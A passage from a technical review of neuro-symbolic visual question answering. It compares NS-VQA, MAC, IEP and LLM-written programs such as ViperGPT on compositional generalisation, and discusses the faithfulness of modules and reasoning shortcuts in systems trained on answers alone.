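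On the closest ordinary CLEVR questions, NS-VQA scored 100% in every case and MAC scored between 92% and 99%. Compared with those scores, NS-VQA did well on the first four tests and badly on the three with "and" or "or". Its 33.3% on the "and" test is about what guessing would score. If the questions ask about colour, shape, size and material equally often, a random choice among the possible answers is right 36% of the time.

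MAC's average scores on the last three tests are higher than NS-VQA's, but MAC is clearly better only on the "and" test. NS-VQA's scores on these tests varied by 18 to 28 points between training runs, and MAC's by 13 to 25. When Bahdanau and colleagues ran the original MAC code instead of their own version, it scored 77% on the "and" test but only 58% and 55% on the two "or" tests.

Training on just 252 new questions with their correct programs raised NS-VQA to 100% on all seven tests. With only the answers, it did nearly as well on six tests but stayed at 51.2% on the "and" test. The correct program for that test had such a low probability that REINFORCE never sampled it, even though, based on the training settings, questions from the test came up about 360,000 times, counting repeated copies.

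MAC doesn't search for a program, so back-propagation could adjust it after every wrong answer, and it reached 93.0% on the same test. But it fell short of its ordinary CLEVR accuracy on nearly all the tests, whereas NS-VQA either learned a new kind of question completely or failed to learn it. An exhaustive search over valid programs, like the one NS-CL uses in the third stage of its training, might have found the missing program, though it would also have found spurious ones.

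### The right program with learned steps

The CLOSURE tests also show that a system can have the right plan and still fail at the steps. IEP's plan is an explicit program, but each step is a small neural network. Bahdanau and colleagues gave IEP's modules the correct programs, which ruled out parser errors, and the modules still scored only 65% on the "and" test and 45% and 48% on the two "or" tests. In training, the "or" network had only received arrays from certain other modules, and it did not work well on arrays from `same_size`.

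Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that the arrays were too large. An array of 25,088 numbers can hold a lot of incidental detail about which module produced it, and the next module can come to depend on that detail. In their replacement, Vector-NMN, each module receives the image directly and passes on only a short vector containing the largest value of each feature across all positions. Given the correct programs, Vector-NMN scored 86%, 92% and 89% on the same three tests and over 98% on the other four.

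Neither giving IEP's modules direct access to the image nor sharing weights between modules while still passing arrays was enough, which suggests that the short vector is the main cause of the improvement. NS-VQA takes the same idea further by passing lists such as [2, 4], which contain no information about the operation that produced them.

With programs from the learned parser, Vector-NMN scored 33%, 65% and 47% on the three tests with "and" and "or". NS-VQA, which used the same kind of parser with a completely different executor, scored 33%, 70% and 50%. Both systems' errors on these tests therefore come mostly from the parser.

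Module networks also struggle with new questions about photographs. Du and colleagues tested several systems on GQA-SGL, 200 questions that combine GQA's phrases in new ways. Two module networks that used the correct programs scored 52% and 54%, compared with 58% and 59% for two pretrained neural models and 61% for DEAL. With only 200 questions, a difference of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

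### Questions in people's own words

All of CLOSURE's wording comes from templates, whereas CLEVR-Humans has questions that people wrote about CLEVR pictures, using words that CLEVR's generator never produces. Johnson and colleagues had three workers answer each question and dropped any that most workers got wrong, so the remaining questions should be answerable from the picture.

Yi and colleagues first trained NS-VQA's parser on programs from CLEVR, then adapted it to the human questions with REINFORCE.

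| CLEVR programs in training | IEP | NS-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38.7% | 60.2% |
| 200 | 40.1% | 65.2% |
| 500 | 49.2% | 67.8% |
| 1,000 | 63.4% | 67.8% |
| 18,000 | 66.6% | 67.0% |

When trained on few programs, NS-VQA was far ahead of IEP, as it was on CLEVR, probably because its operations are fixed. Some of the lead may also come from its initial word vectors, which came from a large collection of text, while Johnson and colleagues gave IEP random vectors for words that don't appear in CLEVR.

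NS-VQA stopped improving at about 68%, and with 18,000 programs the two systems scored the same. The pictures are ordinary CLEVR scenes, which NS-VQA's vision component recognises almost perfectly, so most of the remaining errors must come from the parser or from questions that the DSL doesn't cover. Bahdanau and colleagues give "Are all the balls small?" as an example that goes beyond CLEVR. The DSL has no operation for "all", but a program could still answer the question by checking that the number of balls equals the number of small balls. The parser would have to learn this method from rewards alone.

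Synonyms also lower the accuracy of concept networks. Kamali and colleagues replaced concept names in CLEVR's correct programs with similar words, such as "huge" for "large" and "burgundy" for "red". The accuracy of LEFT, which has a separate network for each concept, fell to 81.9% when one name changed and to 49.5% when all of them changed. NeSyCoCo, which feeds a word vector for the concept into one shared network, scored 92.1% and 73.4% respectively.

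The word vectors helped with some synonyms but not others. NeSyCoCo's scores for "huge" and "large" had a correlation of 0.97. But its scores for "sphere" and "cube" were almost uncorrelated with its scores for "ball" (−0.02) and "box" (0.06), the words people would use most often for these shapes.

A parser already trained on English handles new sentence structures much better. Kamali and colleagues used the large language model Llama 3.1 70B to write NeSyCoCo's programs, and tested the system on ReaSCAN, where the task is to find the object a command describes. One test joins clauses with "that is" where the training commands used "and". NeSyCoCo found the right object 95.9% of the time, compared with 27.7% and 21.7% for two neural systems. On a test with three clauses instead of two, NeSyCoCo scored 96.8% and the better neural system 92.5%. That neural system was slightly ahead on new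 combinations of colour, size and shape, averaging about 99% to NeSyCoCo's 97%.

### More objects, longer programs and a new colour

If a fixed executor has an advantage, it should be on larger problems. Mao and colleagues trained several systems on scenes with fewer than six objects and questions whose programs had a depth below five, roughly a short chain of operations. They then tested the systems on scenes with more objects, on deeper programs, and on both together.

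| Test | MAC | IEP | TbD | NS-CL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small scenes, short programs | 97.3% | 96.1% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| Small scenes, all programs | – | 92.1% | 94.5% | 98.9% |
| All scenes, short programs | 92.9% | 91.5% | 94.3% | 98.7% |
| All scenes, all programs | – | 90.9% | 91.9% | 98.8% |

NS-CL lost almost nothing, while the others lost four to seven points. But two details of the set-up limit what we can conclude from these figures. Every system with explicit programs used a parser trained on the full dataset, so long questions were new to the vision networks and the modules but not to the parser. MAC has no separate parser to train this way, so Mao and colleagues left it out of the tests with longer programs. They also removed counting questions about more than six objects, because the neural systems could not give an answer outside their training range.

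The first detail favours NS-CL, since CLOSURE shows how badly a parser can do on structures it has not seen. The second works against it, because NS-CL counts by summing and can reach 9 as easily as 5. The test is still fair to the other components, and its results support the design. NS-CL examines each object separately and applies fixed operations to the results, so adding a tenth object or another `Relate` does not require a network to do anything new.

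NS-CL had a smaller advantage when learning a new colour. Mao and colleagues trained three systems on pictures without purple objects, then on 100 pictures that each contained at least one. NS-CL answered 93.9% of questions about pictures with purple objects correctly, and the neural systems IEP and TbD scored about five and six points lower. NS-CL had to learn only one new vector and could reuse its colour network. All three systems again used a parser trained on the whole dataset, which included the word "purple".

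### Large multimodal models on similar tests

CoGenT is a valid test only if the system has never seen the combinations in split B. A model pretrained on much of the internet has certainly seen red cubes, so a high score would no longer show that it can recombine what it has learned. Recent studies therefore vary other things, mainly the number of objects.

*Auto-Comp* (2026) tests whether a model matches the right colours to the right shapes. Three open multimodal models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma 3 12B and InternVL3-14B, chose correctly in about 74% to 85% of cases with two objects, but only 34% to 48% with three. Part of the drop is due to chance, since guessing would give 50% with two objects and 17% with three. But as a share of the possible improvement over guessing, the models' scores still fell from 47–71% to 21–37%. NS-VQA is designed to avoid pairing colours with the wrong shapes in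 this way, because its table gives each object its own row for colour and shape.

Dividing a picture into objects isn't enough by itself to generalise to new combinations of attributes, however. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) compares ordinary image features with the same features grouped by object, on questions about combinations of attributes missing from training. With SigLIP2, a standard image network, the ordinary features gave 88% accuracy on textured CLEVR-like scenes for the easiest training set and 58% for the hardest, while the grouped features gave 87% and 59%. Both versions answer the questions with a neural network, which can still mix up attributes within an object, as NS-VQA's shape classifier did.

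*On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports that current vision-language models fail when test pictures have more objects or longer chains of dependence than the training pictures. It attributes the failure to processing the whole image at once, which lets models learn shortcuts that stop working in more complicated pictures. Models that saw only one small region at a time did generalise, on three synthetic tasks and one real one. Similarly, the system for hand drawings adds one command at a time.

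Recent closed models also struggle with visual perception. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 problems, such as counting the connected pieces in a picture. GPT-5.5 solved nine and Claude Fable 5 solved three, while three people averaged 96%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may do better. The results suggest that perception limits even models that reason very well, though the exam doesn't test recombination.

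### What the executor contributes

At least on CLEVR, the symbolic part is now easy once vision and parsing are done. In *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026), language models write the logic rules that compute answers from correct facts about the scene and the question. The rules from three frontier models gave the correct answer to every CLEVR question, and those from GPT-5 did so for 98.7%.

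Kamali and colleagues report results for LEFT on a harder set of tasks, multi-step puzzles about CLEVR scenes, which it had not trained on. LEFT solved 92% with correct programs and 75% with programs from a language model. LLaVA-NeXT, a multimodal model that answers directly, solved 45%. Explicit programs were a large advantage even though some were wrong, but errors in turning questions into programs lowered LEFT's accuracy by 17 points.

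On ordinary CLEVR questions, split systems have nearly lost their advantage over neural models alone. *NePTune* (2025) describes a system that runs programs on top of InternVL2.5, a multimodal model, without training on CLEVR. The system scored 92.65%, only 2.4 points more than InternVL2.5 alone. ViperGPT, an earlier system in which a language model writes a Python program that calls ready-made vision tools, scored 36.05% in the same comparison.

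The executor therefore accounts for the gains that come with size and structure: exact counts, longer chains of operations, and operations that work in any order. It does not help a system recognise a red cube after training only on red cylinders, or work out what "and" joins in an unfamiliar sentence. In those cases the executor uses the wrong row or runs the wrong program without correcting it, which is how NS-VQA could score 99.8% on one half of CoGenT and fall below every neural system on the other.

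## Does a readable program show how the answer was reached?

When NS-VQA gave wrong answers about red cubes, Yi and colleagues could check its table of objects and see the cubes listed as cylinders. A purely neural system that makes the same mistake has no such table to check. Chaudhuri describes interpreting a learned program as reading its code step by step. Software can also analyse the code to work out some of its properties.

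Suppose a system runs the 14-step CLEVR program that compares the material of a large object with that of a small cube, and it answers "no" when the right answer is "yes". The record of the run has "metal" at step 8 and "rubber" at step 13. The small cube in the picture is metal, so the vision networks are at fault. If the record had `relate_right` at step 5, the parser would be at fault instead, because the question contains the word "left". A person can then retrain or replace only the faulty component. A person can also edit a program directly, without any new training, for example by adding an exception for ambulances to a rule that makes a car stop for red lights, or by raising a loop limit to extend a drawing.

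The executor guarantees only that the answer follows from the program and the symbols. The program may not match the question, and the symbols may not match the picture.

### The price of a readable program

Chaudhuri's example of a readable classifier, which detects when one laboratory mouse sniffs another, scored 0.87 against 0.89 for a recurrent network. Shah, Zhan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics*, found it with a search method named NEAR. The search works as follows:

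1. Start with an empty program, which is a single gap.
2. Fill a gap using one of the DSL's rules, which may leave new gaps. Each rule has a cost, so longer programs cost more.
3. Put a small neural network in every remaining gap and train the result on the data. A flexible network should fit at least as well as any expression that could go there, so the remaining error is an optimistic estimate of what this partial program can achieve.
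4. Continue from the partial program with the lowest sum of rule costs and estimated error. Stop when a program without gaps has the lowest sum.

The finished program contains no networks, so NEAR is a guided search and doesn't divide the problem between neural and symbolic components as NS-VQA does. If none of its estimates is more than ε too high, the program it returns scores at most ε worse than the best one on the search objective.

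The 0.87 is the accuracy of a single program. NEAR's programs for this task averaged 0.82 or 0.83, depending on the version of the search. The table compares the recurrent network with the version that did better on sniffs. F1 combines the share of reported events that are real with the share of real events that the classifier reports.

| Task | Program, accuracy | Network, accuracy | Program, F1 | Network, F1 |
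|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse sniffing | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Mouse doing nothing of interest | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Seven actions of fruit flies | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Basketball player with the ball | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The programs lose 3 to 9 points of accuracy and 2 to 7 points of F1, so the mouse program's loss is smaller than usual. Accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a program detects sniffing, which is apparently uncommon in these data. A simple enumeration of short programs reached 0.85 accuracy on sniffing, higher than NEAR, but its F1 was only 0.22.

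Readability varies among programs too. Shah and colleagues can raise the penalty on each rule to get shorter programs. With a high penalty, NEAR found a sniff program that averages the positions of the mice over ten frames and reports a sniff when the intruder is near the right side of the cage and both mice are near the bottom. Its F1 was 0.22, and a reader can see why, because the rule describes where sniffing tends to happen rather than the behavior itself. A network could have learned the same rule without anyone noticing. The program with an F1 of 0.46 combines position, velocity and distance, and Shah and colleagues found it harder to interpret.

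Even the short program that scored 0.87 needs careful reading. It computes three quantities for each video frame:

- **Condition:** 0.0217 × distance − 0.2785
- **"Then" branch:** 3.7426 plus small multiples of four acceleration values
- **"Else" branch:** 1.822 − 0.2143 × distance

NEAR's `if` is a smooth approximation, because training needs a gradient, so a negative condition doesn't simply select the "else" branch as a reader would naturally assume. The program outputs σ(β · condition) × "then" + (1 − σ(β · condition)) × "else", where β sets how sharp the switch is, so both branches always contribute. Suppose the distance is 10, the accelerations are zero, β is 1 and a score above zero means a sniff. The condition is −0.06, so an ordinary `if` would return the "else" value of −0.32, meaning no sniff. The smooth version returns 0.48 × 3.74 + 0.52 × (−0.32), or about 1.6, meaning a sniff.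 The program is fully explicit, but a person has to do the calculation to know what it does.

### Right answers from wrong programs

A spurious program returns the right answer by the wrong method. The invented CLEVR scene had two metal cubes and two rubber spheres, and the answer to the question about matching materials was "yes". A program that counts the metal things, counts the rubber things and checks whether the numbers are equal also returns "yes". Each step is readable and correct, but the program doesn't address the question. If someone added another metal object where it didn't affect the correct answer, the program would wrongly return "no".

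Training on answers alone can reward a wrong program that happens to give the right answer. When the answer is "yes" or "no", a wrong program has roughly an even chance of earning the same reward as the right one, and REINFORCE then treats the two alike.

CLEVR includes the true program for each question, so Yi and colleagues could check how often IEP and NS-VQA recovered it.

| True programs in training | IEP | NS-VQA |
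|---|---|---|
| 500 | few or none | 88% |
| just over 1,000 | begins to recover some | – |
| 9,000 | about half | nearly all |

Trained with 9,000 programs, IEP answered 88.6% of questions correctly in its developers' tests. If the two measurements are comparable, at least four in ten of its right answers came from a program that differs from the true one. Some of these programs may be harmless variants, such as filtering by shape before colour. But Yi and colleagues show examples in which IEP produced a long, wrong program and still got the right answer.

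IEP can reach a right answer through a wrong program more easily than NS-VQA can, because its steps are networks that train together with the program generator and can adapt to a wrong program. NS-VQA's steps are fixed code, so a wrong program has fewer ways to produce a right answer. Still, NS-VQA answered 99.8% of questions correctly with only 270 training programs, and some of those right answers probably came from wrong programs too.

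### Modules that don't do what their names say

Even a correct program can mislead readers about how a system reached its answer if neural networks carry out the steps. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, measured how often these networks, called modules, are faithful. They define a module as faithful if its output matches what a person would expect from its name. Their main test was NLVR2, a dataset in which a system judges whether a sentence about two photographs is true.

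To check "All the dogs are black" against a photograph, the program finds the dogs, counts them, keeps the black ones, counts those and compares the two numbers. A basic module network correctly answered "false", but its `find[dogs]` module had missed a dog that wasn't black, because it had learned to do part of the filtering meant for `filter[black]`. The output of `find[dogs]` would therefore mislead a reader about what was in the photograph.

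Subramanian and colleagues gave every system the correct programs, so parsing errors could not affect the results. For 536 examples, people marked the regions that each module should select. The researchers compared these regions with the modules' choices using F1. A perfect module could score at most 0.89, because the object detector's boxes don't always match the regions that people drew.

| Version of the module network | Accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
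|---|---|---|
| `count` can look at image features | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| `count` adds up the probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| `count` adjusts for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| … and `find` and `filter` train on labelled objects first | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| … and each module sees only its own words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| … with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate version was by far the least faithful. Its `count` module could look at the picture, so it could find the answer by itself without the other modules learning their steps. In one example, `find` gave meaningless probabilities for most boxes, and `count` still returned the correct number, three. Limiting `count` to the other modules' outputs makes the answer depend more on them. But adding up probabilities, as NS-CL does, gives wrong counts on photographs with many boxes, because twenty boxes with a 5% chance each would count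 as one object.

The third change deals with a less obvious leak of information. A modern language network represents each word together with its context, so the representation of "llamas" can also carry the meaning of "eating". In one example, `find[llamas]` selected no llamas, apparently because it was searching for llamas that were eating. It found the llamas when the researchers hid the other words.

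The best version scored 0.47 for faithfulness, still little more than half the maximum, at a loss of 2.5 points of accuracy. Faithfulness also depended on how common the object was. `find` scored 0.71 for dogs but 0.05 for safety pins.

On DROP, a set of questions about written passages, one module could extract an answer directly, without the program's other steps. Removing it made the remaining modules more faithful but lowered the score from 63.5 to 60.8. Training the modules on their expected intermediate outputs made them much more faithful and raised the score slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7.

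The evidence is mixed on whether faithful modules generalise better. On three NLVR2 tests with longer programs or new combinations of modules, the least faithful version tended to do best. On DROP, a system was trained on questions about maximums and "greater than" and tested on minimums and "less than". Extra training on intermediate outputs raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3.

### Symbols with the wrong meaning

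NS-VQA's steps can't drift in this way because people wrote them as code. But a system that learns its symbols from answers alone can learn a reasoning shortcut, in which wrong symbols still give the right answers, as in the digit network that labeled every image 0. Let s be the true symbols for an input, α(s) the symbols the network outputs, and h the program. The network has learned a shortcut if h(α(s)) = h(s) for every s in the training data, but α(s) differs from s for at least one input.

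Manhaeve and colleagues built a small task to study this in DeepProbLog, which trains networks on the probability of the right answer. Each image shows two coins and is labeled "same" or "different". Two networks each take the image and output "heads" or "tails", and the program compares their outputs. If each network learns to classify one coin, four assignments fit every label. The table shows them for two images.

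| Assignment | Left heads, right tails | Both heads |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | heads, tails | heads, heads |
| The networks swap coins | tails, heads | heads, heads |
| Both networks swap the names of the faces | tails, heads | tails, tails |
| Both kinds of swap | heads, tails | tails, tails |
| Program's answer in every row | different | same |

Manhaeve and colleagues trained the system 100 times for each number of extra labels. An extra label gives the face of one of the coins, along with "same" or "different".

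| Examples with an extra label | Runs that found the intended solution | Runs that found another solution | Runs that found none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| 5 | 40% | 21% | 39% |
| 10 | 92% | 1% | 7% |
| 20 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| 100 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

Without extra labels, 44 runs found a solution, and 11 of them (one in four) found the intended one, as expected if nothing favours any of the four assignments. Each label shows both which coin a network should read and which face is heads, so ten labels were enough for nearly every run to find the intended solution.

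The 56 failed runs have a different cause, probably a weak signal at the start of training. If the two networks give "heads" the probabilities p and q, the probability of "same" is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Its slope with respect to p is 2q − 1, which is zero when q is one half. If both networks start with probabilities near one half, they therefore get almost no correction from the answer.

The poker task has more symbols. Two players each hold two visible cards and share one hidden card, all from a deck of only jacks, queens, kings and aces. Each example gives the probability of a win, a loss or a draw, such as an 80% chance of a loss. The system must learn to recognise the cards and estimate how often each card is the shared one. To make training more reliable, Manhaeve and colleagues also revealed the shared card in 10% of the examples.

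Six of ten runs recognised every card and estimated the frequencies to within half a percentage point. The other four failed. In some, the network swapped queens and aces, and in others it read both queens and kings as kings. These errors may not be shortcuts in the strict sense, because swapping queens and aces changes who wins some hands. More likely, the networks had got stuck on a reading that fits only part of the data. A person checking one of these runs would still have seen sensible poker rules, even though they were applied to the wrong cards.

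### When a shortcut exists

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, trace shortcuts to four factors:

- **The program.** If a program computes 2a + b from two yes-or-no symbols, each answer from 0 to 3 comes from only one pair of symbols, so the answers reveal the symbols. If it computes "a or b", three different pairs give "yes".
- **The training data.** Suppose the only sums are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The network could read the 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 3 as a 1 and the 2 as a 4 without getting either sum wrong. In all, 60 assignments fit and 59 of them are wrong. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes all 59, because the image in 5 + 5 must be a 5, and each of the other digits then follows.
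- **The training objective.** Training on answers alone doesn't penalise a network for reading two different digits as the same one. An objective that also requires the system to redraw the image from its symbols does.
- **The network.** A network that sees all the inputs together can learn many more wrong assignments than one that reads each input separately.

The number of shortcuts depends heavily on whether a network reads its inputs together or separately. Suppose a program checks whether two bits differ, which is the coin task in another form. A network that reads both bits together can map each of the four possible inputs to either of the two pairs that give the right answer. This allows 16 assignments, of which 15 are shortcuts. The coin networks have the same problem because both see the whole image. One could output "heads" when the coins match and "tails" when they don't, while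 the other always outputs "heads". If a single network reads each bit separately, only one shortcut remains, which reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

If M combinations of symbols lead to the same answer, an unrestricted network can map each of them to any of the M without changing the answer, which multiplies the number of assignments that fit by Mᴹ. For example, if a car may go only when there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian, one of the eight combinations of the three symbols gives "go" and seven give "stop". This leaves 7⁷ = 823,543 assignments that fit every answer, and only one of them is correct. More data can't help, because the count already assumes that the training data contain all eight combinations.

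Ordinary digit addition has no shortcuts if the data are varied enough and one network reads each image separately, because two images of the same digit add up to twice that digit, and no two digits have the same double. This helps explain why DeepProbLog learned digits so well from sums. The guarantee weakens with longer sums, however. Marconato and colleagues cite a bound in which, for sums of k digits, the error on single digits can shrink as slowly as the k-th root of the error on the answers.

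Shortcuts don't lower accuracy on data like the training data, so a developer who needs only correct answers can ignore them. The harm appears when someone reads or reuses the symbols. Suppose a car's network confuses pedestrians with red lights. The car stops correctly for both, but when it stops for a pedestrian, it gives a red light as the reason. If someone then installs the ambulance rule, which allows the car to pass red lights in an emergency, the car may drive on with people in the road. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would also be misleading, because it would apply to the symbol "pedestrian", not to people.

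### Remedies, and what each leaves

Labelling the symbols is the most direct remedy. In the coin task, ten labels raised the share of intended solutions from 11% to 92%, but that task has only two symbols with two values each. A network that reads all its symbols together could fit the labelled combinations and still misread the rest, so in the worst case people would have to label every combination.

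| Remedy | Wrong assignments it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for symbols | those that conflict with the labels | errors on combinations nobody labelled |
| A separate reading of each object | those that mix up objects | a consistent swap, such as 0 for 1 |
| Redrawing the input from the symbols | those that merge two digits | a consistent swap |
| A penalty for overusing one symbol | often, reading everything as 0 | a consistent swap |
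| An extra rule in the program | those that break the rule | those that the rule allows |

*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) describes a way to use fewer labels. The network classifies an input by its distance from a few labelled examples of each symbol, known as prototypes. According to Marconato and colleagues, one labelled prototype per symbol removes as many shortcuts as full labelling, provided that inputs with the same symbol form clear clusters. Images of digits form such clusters more readily than images of pedestrians partly hidden in traffic.

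Training on a second task with the same symbols can also help, depending on the task. Marconato and colleagues take the example that has only two sums, 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, add each pair's product as a second label, and conclude that only the correct assignment then fits. But exchanging 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, changes neither the sums nor the products. A third label for which digit is larger would rule out these exchanges.

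Extra rules aren't always possible. A driving program can include a rule that red and green lights never appear together, which helps to separate red lights from pedestrians, but adding a rule to addition would change what addition means. Remedies can also conflict, as some methods stop the network from becoming too certain of any symbol, while training on labels pushes it towards certainty.

Developers can check a task for shortcuts before training. Marconato and colleagues describe countrss, a tool that turns the question into a logical formula and estimates how many shortcuts the task has. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, instead check whether the rules allow only the intended assignment. A simple test is to swap two symbol values in a valid assignment. If the result is also valid, the task has a shortcut,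 but a task can pass this test and still have one. Takemura and colleagues also give a repair method that adds constraints until only the intended assignment is left. They prove that a full check is coNP-complete and that finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, so no known method does either quickly on every task.

These analyses assume that the rules connect symbols to answers. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes another kind of shortcut, which appears when rules provide most of the training signal. A network can always satisfy the rule "if P, then Q" by never predicting P, without learning Q. For example, a driving network that never detects pedestrians can't break a rule about stopping for them.

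If a shortcut can't be removed, the system can at least show which symbols to distrust. A method named bears trains several networks, usually 5 to 10, to find different assignments that all give the right answers. In the driving example, the networks would agree on green lights but disagree on which symbol means "pedestrian", so their average would be confident about green lights and uncertain about the other two symbols. People can then label the uncertain symbols first, which takes fewer labels than choosing examples by a single network's confidence.

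One network usually can't express this uncertainty, because most systems predict each symbol independently. Suppose two images show a 1 and a 0, the program checks whether the digits differ, and the network can't tell which digit is which. It should give probability one half to (1, 0) and one half to (0, 1). If it predicts each digit independently at one half, it gives a quarter to each of the four possible pairs, so half of the probability goes to (1, 1) and (0, 0), for which the program returns the wrong answer. Training therefore pushes the network towards confidence in a single assignment, which may be wrong.

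### Programs and written reasoning

A language model can also write out steps before its answer, and the text may look much like the record of a program run. Mo and Liu trained their model for 3D rooms on English versions of program runs, so that it lists the objects it has found at each step. But no executor runs those steps, and the same network writes both the steps and the answer. The text can influence the answer because the network reads it, but the network also has the original question and its internal activations, so the answer need not follow from the last line. A model can therefore write a wrong step and still answer correctly, or write a sound argument for an answer that it reached another way.

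The steps of an executed program determine its answer exactly. If someone changes `relate_left` to `relate_right`, the executor computes the answer from a different list of objects. Anyone can rerun the program and get the same result. To find out whether a step in a model's written reasoning mattered, a researcher has to alter the text, let the model continue, and see whether the answer changes. This gives evidence about that one case.

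Written reasoning covers far more tasks than any DSL, because an executor runs only what its DSL can express. But the executor can't skip a written step or use one that isn't in the program. This guarantee doesn't extend to the neural component of a split system, which also computes without visible steps. If the network reads a queen as an ace, the record of the run doesn't show why.

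## What changes when a large language model writes the program?

NS-VQA's question parser learned from 270 correct programs and could use only the operations that people had written for CLEVR. A large language model has been trained on huge amounts of code, so it can write a program for a new kind of question from a few examples in its prompt. Since 2022, researchers have replaced the parser with such models, and networks trained for one dataset with general pretrained vision models.

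### VisProg and ViperGPT

*Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) introduced VisProg, a system in which GPT-3 writes the program. The prompt lists example questions with hand-written programs and ends with the new question. GPT-3 continues the pattern by writing a program for that question, with no change to its weights. Each line of a program names one of 20 modules, its inputs and a variable for the result. Some modules are pretrained vision models, such as an object detector, and others are ordinary Python functions that crop a picture or do arithmetic. For GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs, Gupta and Kembhavi wrote programs for only 31 examples.

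One question in GQA is whether a small truck is to the left or the right of some people in helmets. VisProg's program finds the people, crops the image to the area on their left, and uses a vision model to check whether that area contains a small truck. It returns "left" if so and "right" otherwise. If the vision model misses a truck on the left, the program returns "right" without indicating that anything went wrong.

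Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023), in *ViperGPT*, replaced the fixed list of modules with ordinary Python. Their code-writing model, Codex, receives the question and a description of the available functions, with input and output types, short explanations and examples. It sees neither the picture nor the code behind the functions. For a photograph of children and muffins, one question was "How many muffins can each kid have for it to be fair?" Simplified, Codex's program is:

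```
muffins = image.find("muffin")
children = image.find("kid")
return len(muffins) // len(children)
```

| Line | What computes it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pretrained object detector | 8 image regions |
| 2 | pretrained object detector | 2 image regions |
| 3 | Python | 8 // 2 = 4 |

Codex translated "fair" as an equal split, which CLEVR's language can't express. If the detector missed one muffin, the last line would compute 7 // 2 = 3 and the program would finish without an error. If the detector found no children, Python would stop with a division-by-zero error.

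In NS-VQA, the vision networks fill in the whole table before the program runs. ViperGPT's program calls neural components while it runs, so it computes each fact only when a line uses it. Its `find` function also accepts any short noun phrase, whereas objects in CLEVR have only three shapes and eight colours.

The division between neural and symbolic parts is less clear, though, because the program can leave judgements to a neural network. One ViperGPT function passes a question to GPT-3 and returns the text of its reply. To find a drink without alcohol, the Python program loops over the drinks in the picture, identifies each one with a vision model, and uses GPT-3 to judge whether it contains alcohol.

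Surís and colleagues argue that this design guarantees faithfulness. As with NS-VQA, this is true of the steps and the arithmetic but not of the vision models' outputs. Those models are frozen, though, so they can't learn to do each other's work during training, the way the modules for NLVR2 did.

The table gives ViperGPT's accuracy in percent, with the best scores that Surís and colleagues listed for other systems at the time.

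| Test | Best other system without training on the task | ViperGPT | Best system trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO (find the object a phrase describes) | 58.6 | 72.0 | 94.0 |
| GQA (multi-step questions about photographs) | 44.7 | 48.1 | 72.1 |
| OK-VQA (questions that need outside knowledge) | 50.6 | 51.9 | 58.8 |
| NExT-QA (questions about videos) | – | 60.0 | 63.1 |

These were strong results in 2023 for a system with no training of its own, but the trained systems still scored higher, by more than 20 points on the first two tests. VisProg's gain on GQA was also small, at 2.7 points over ViLT, the vision model it calls. VisProg scored 62.4% on NLVR2 without training on pairs of pictures, by answering questions about each photograph separately and combining the answers with a logical expression.

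### How much of the gain came from the program?

ViperGPT's functions include BLIP-2, a vision-language model that can answer questions by itself. *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* (Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun, 2023) tests how much the rest of the system adds to BLIP-2.

In the original ViperGPT experiments, people had picked a different set of functions for each dataset. Khandelwal and colleagues gave ViperGPT the full set every time. On GQA, its lead over their own run of BLIP-2 fell from 6.2 points to 2.1. On OK-VQA, a lead of 11.1 points became a deficit of 3.6. The original prompts for each dataset weren't public, so other differences in the prompts may explain some of the drop.

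They then tested two versions of ViperGPT, one without BLIP-2 and one with only BLIP-2. The last row of the table shows the better score from two prompts. In the first three columns, a language model judged whether each free-text answer was correct. The last two columns are multiple-choice tests.

| System | VQAv2 | GQA | OK-VQA | A-OKVQA | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 alone | 64.8 | 51.1 | 59.5 | 26.2 | 37.0 |
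| ViperGPT, all functions | 63.9 | 52.6 | 57.1 | 52.9 | 36.0 |
| ViperGPT without BLIP-2 | 55.0 | 46.9 | 49.6 | 43.1 | 33.2 |
| ViperGPT with only BLIP-2 | 64.4 | 47.8 | 53.8 | 58.9 | 47.7 |

For free-text answers, ViperGPT did about as well as BLIP-2 alone. The program helped most on A-OKVQA, where it doubled the score, but its logic may have had little to do with the gain because the two systems selected answers differently. BLIP-2 alone chose the option to which it assigned the highest probability, while ViperGPT used a language model to match the program's text output to the nearest option.

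Khandelwal and colleagues also broke questions down without code. A language model asked one follow-up question at a time in English, BLIP-2 answered it, and the language model decided what to ask next. On free-text questions, this method kept 92% of the performance of a version of ViperGPT that used only BLIP-2, and on A-OKVQA and ScienceQA it outperformed that version by 4% and 17%. Much of the benefit of splitting up these questions therefore doesn't depend on executable code. Few of them need exact counting or long chains of operations, where code is most useful.

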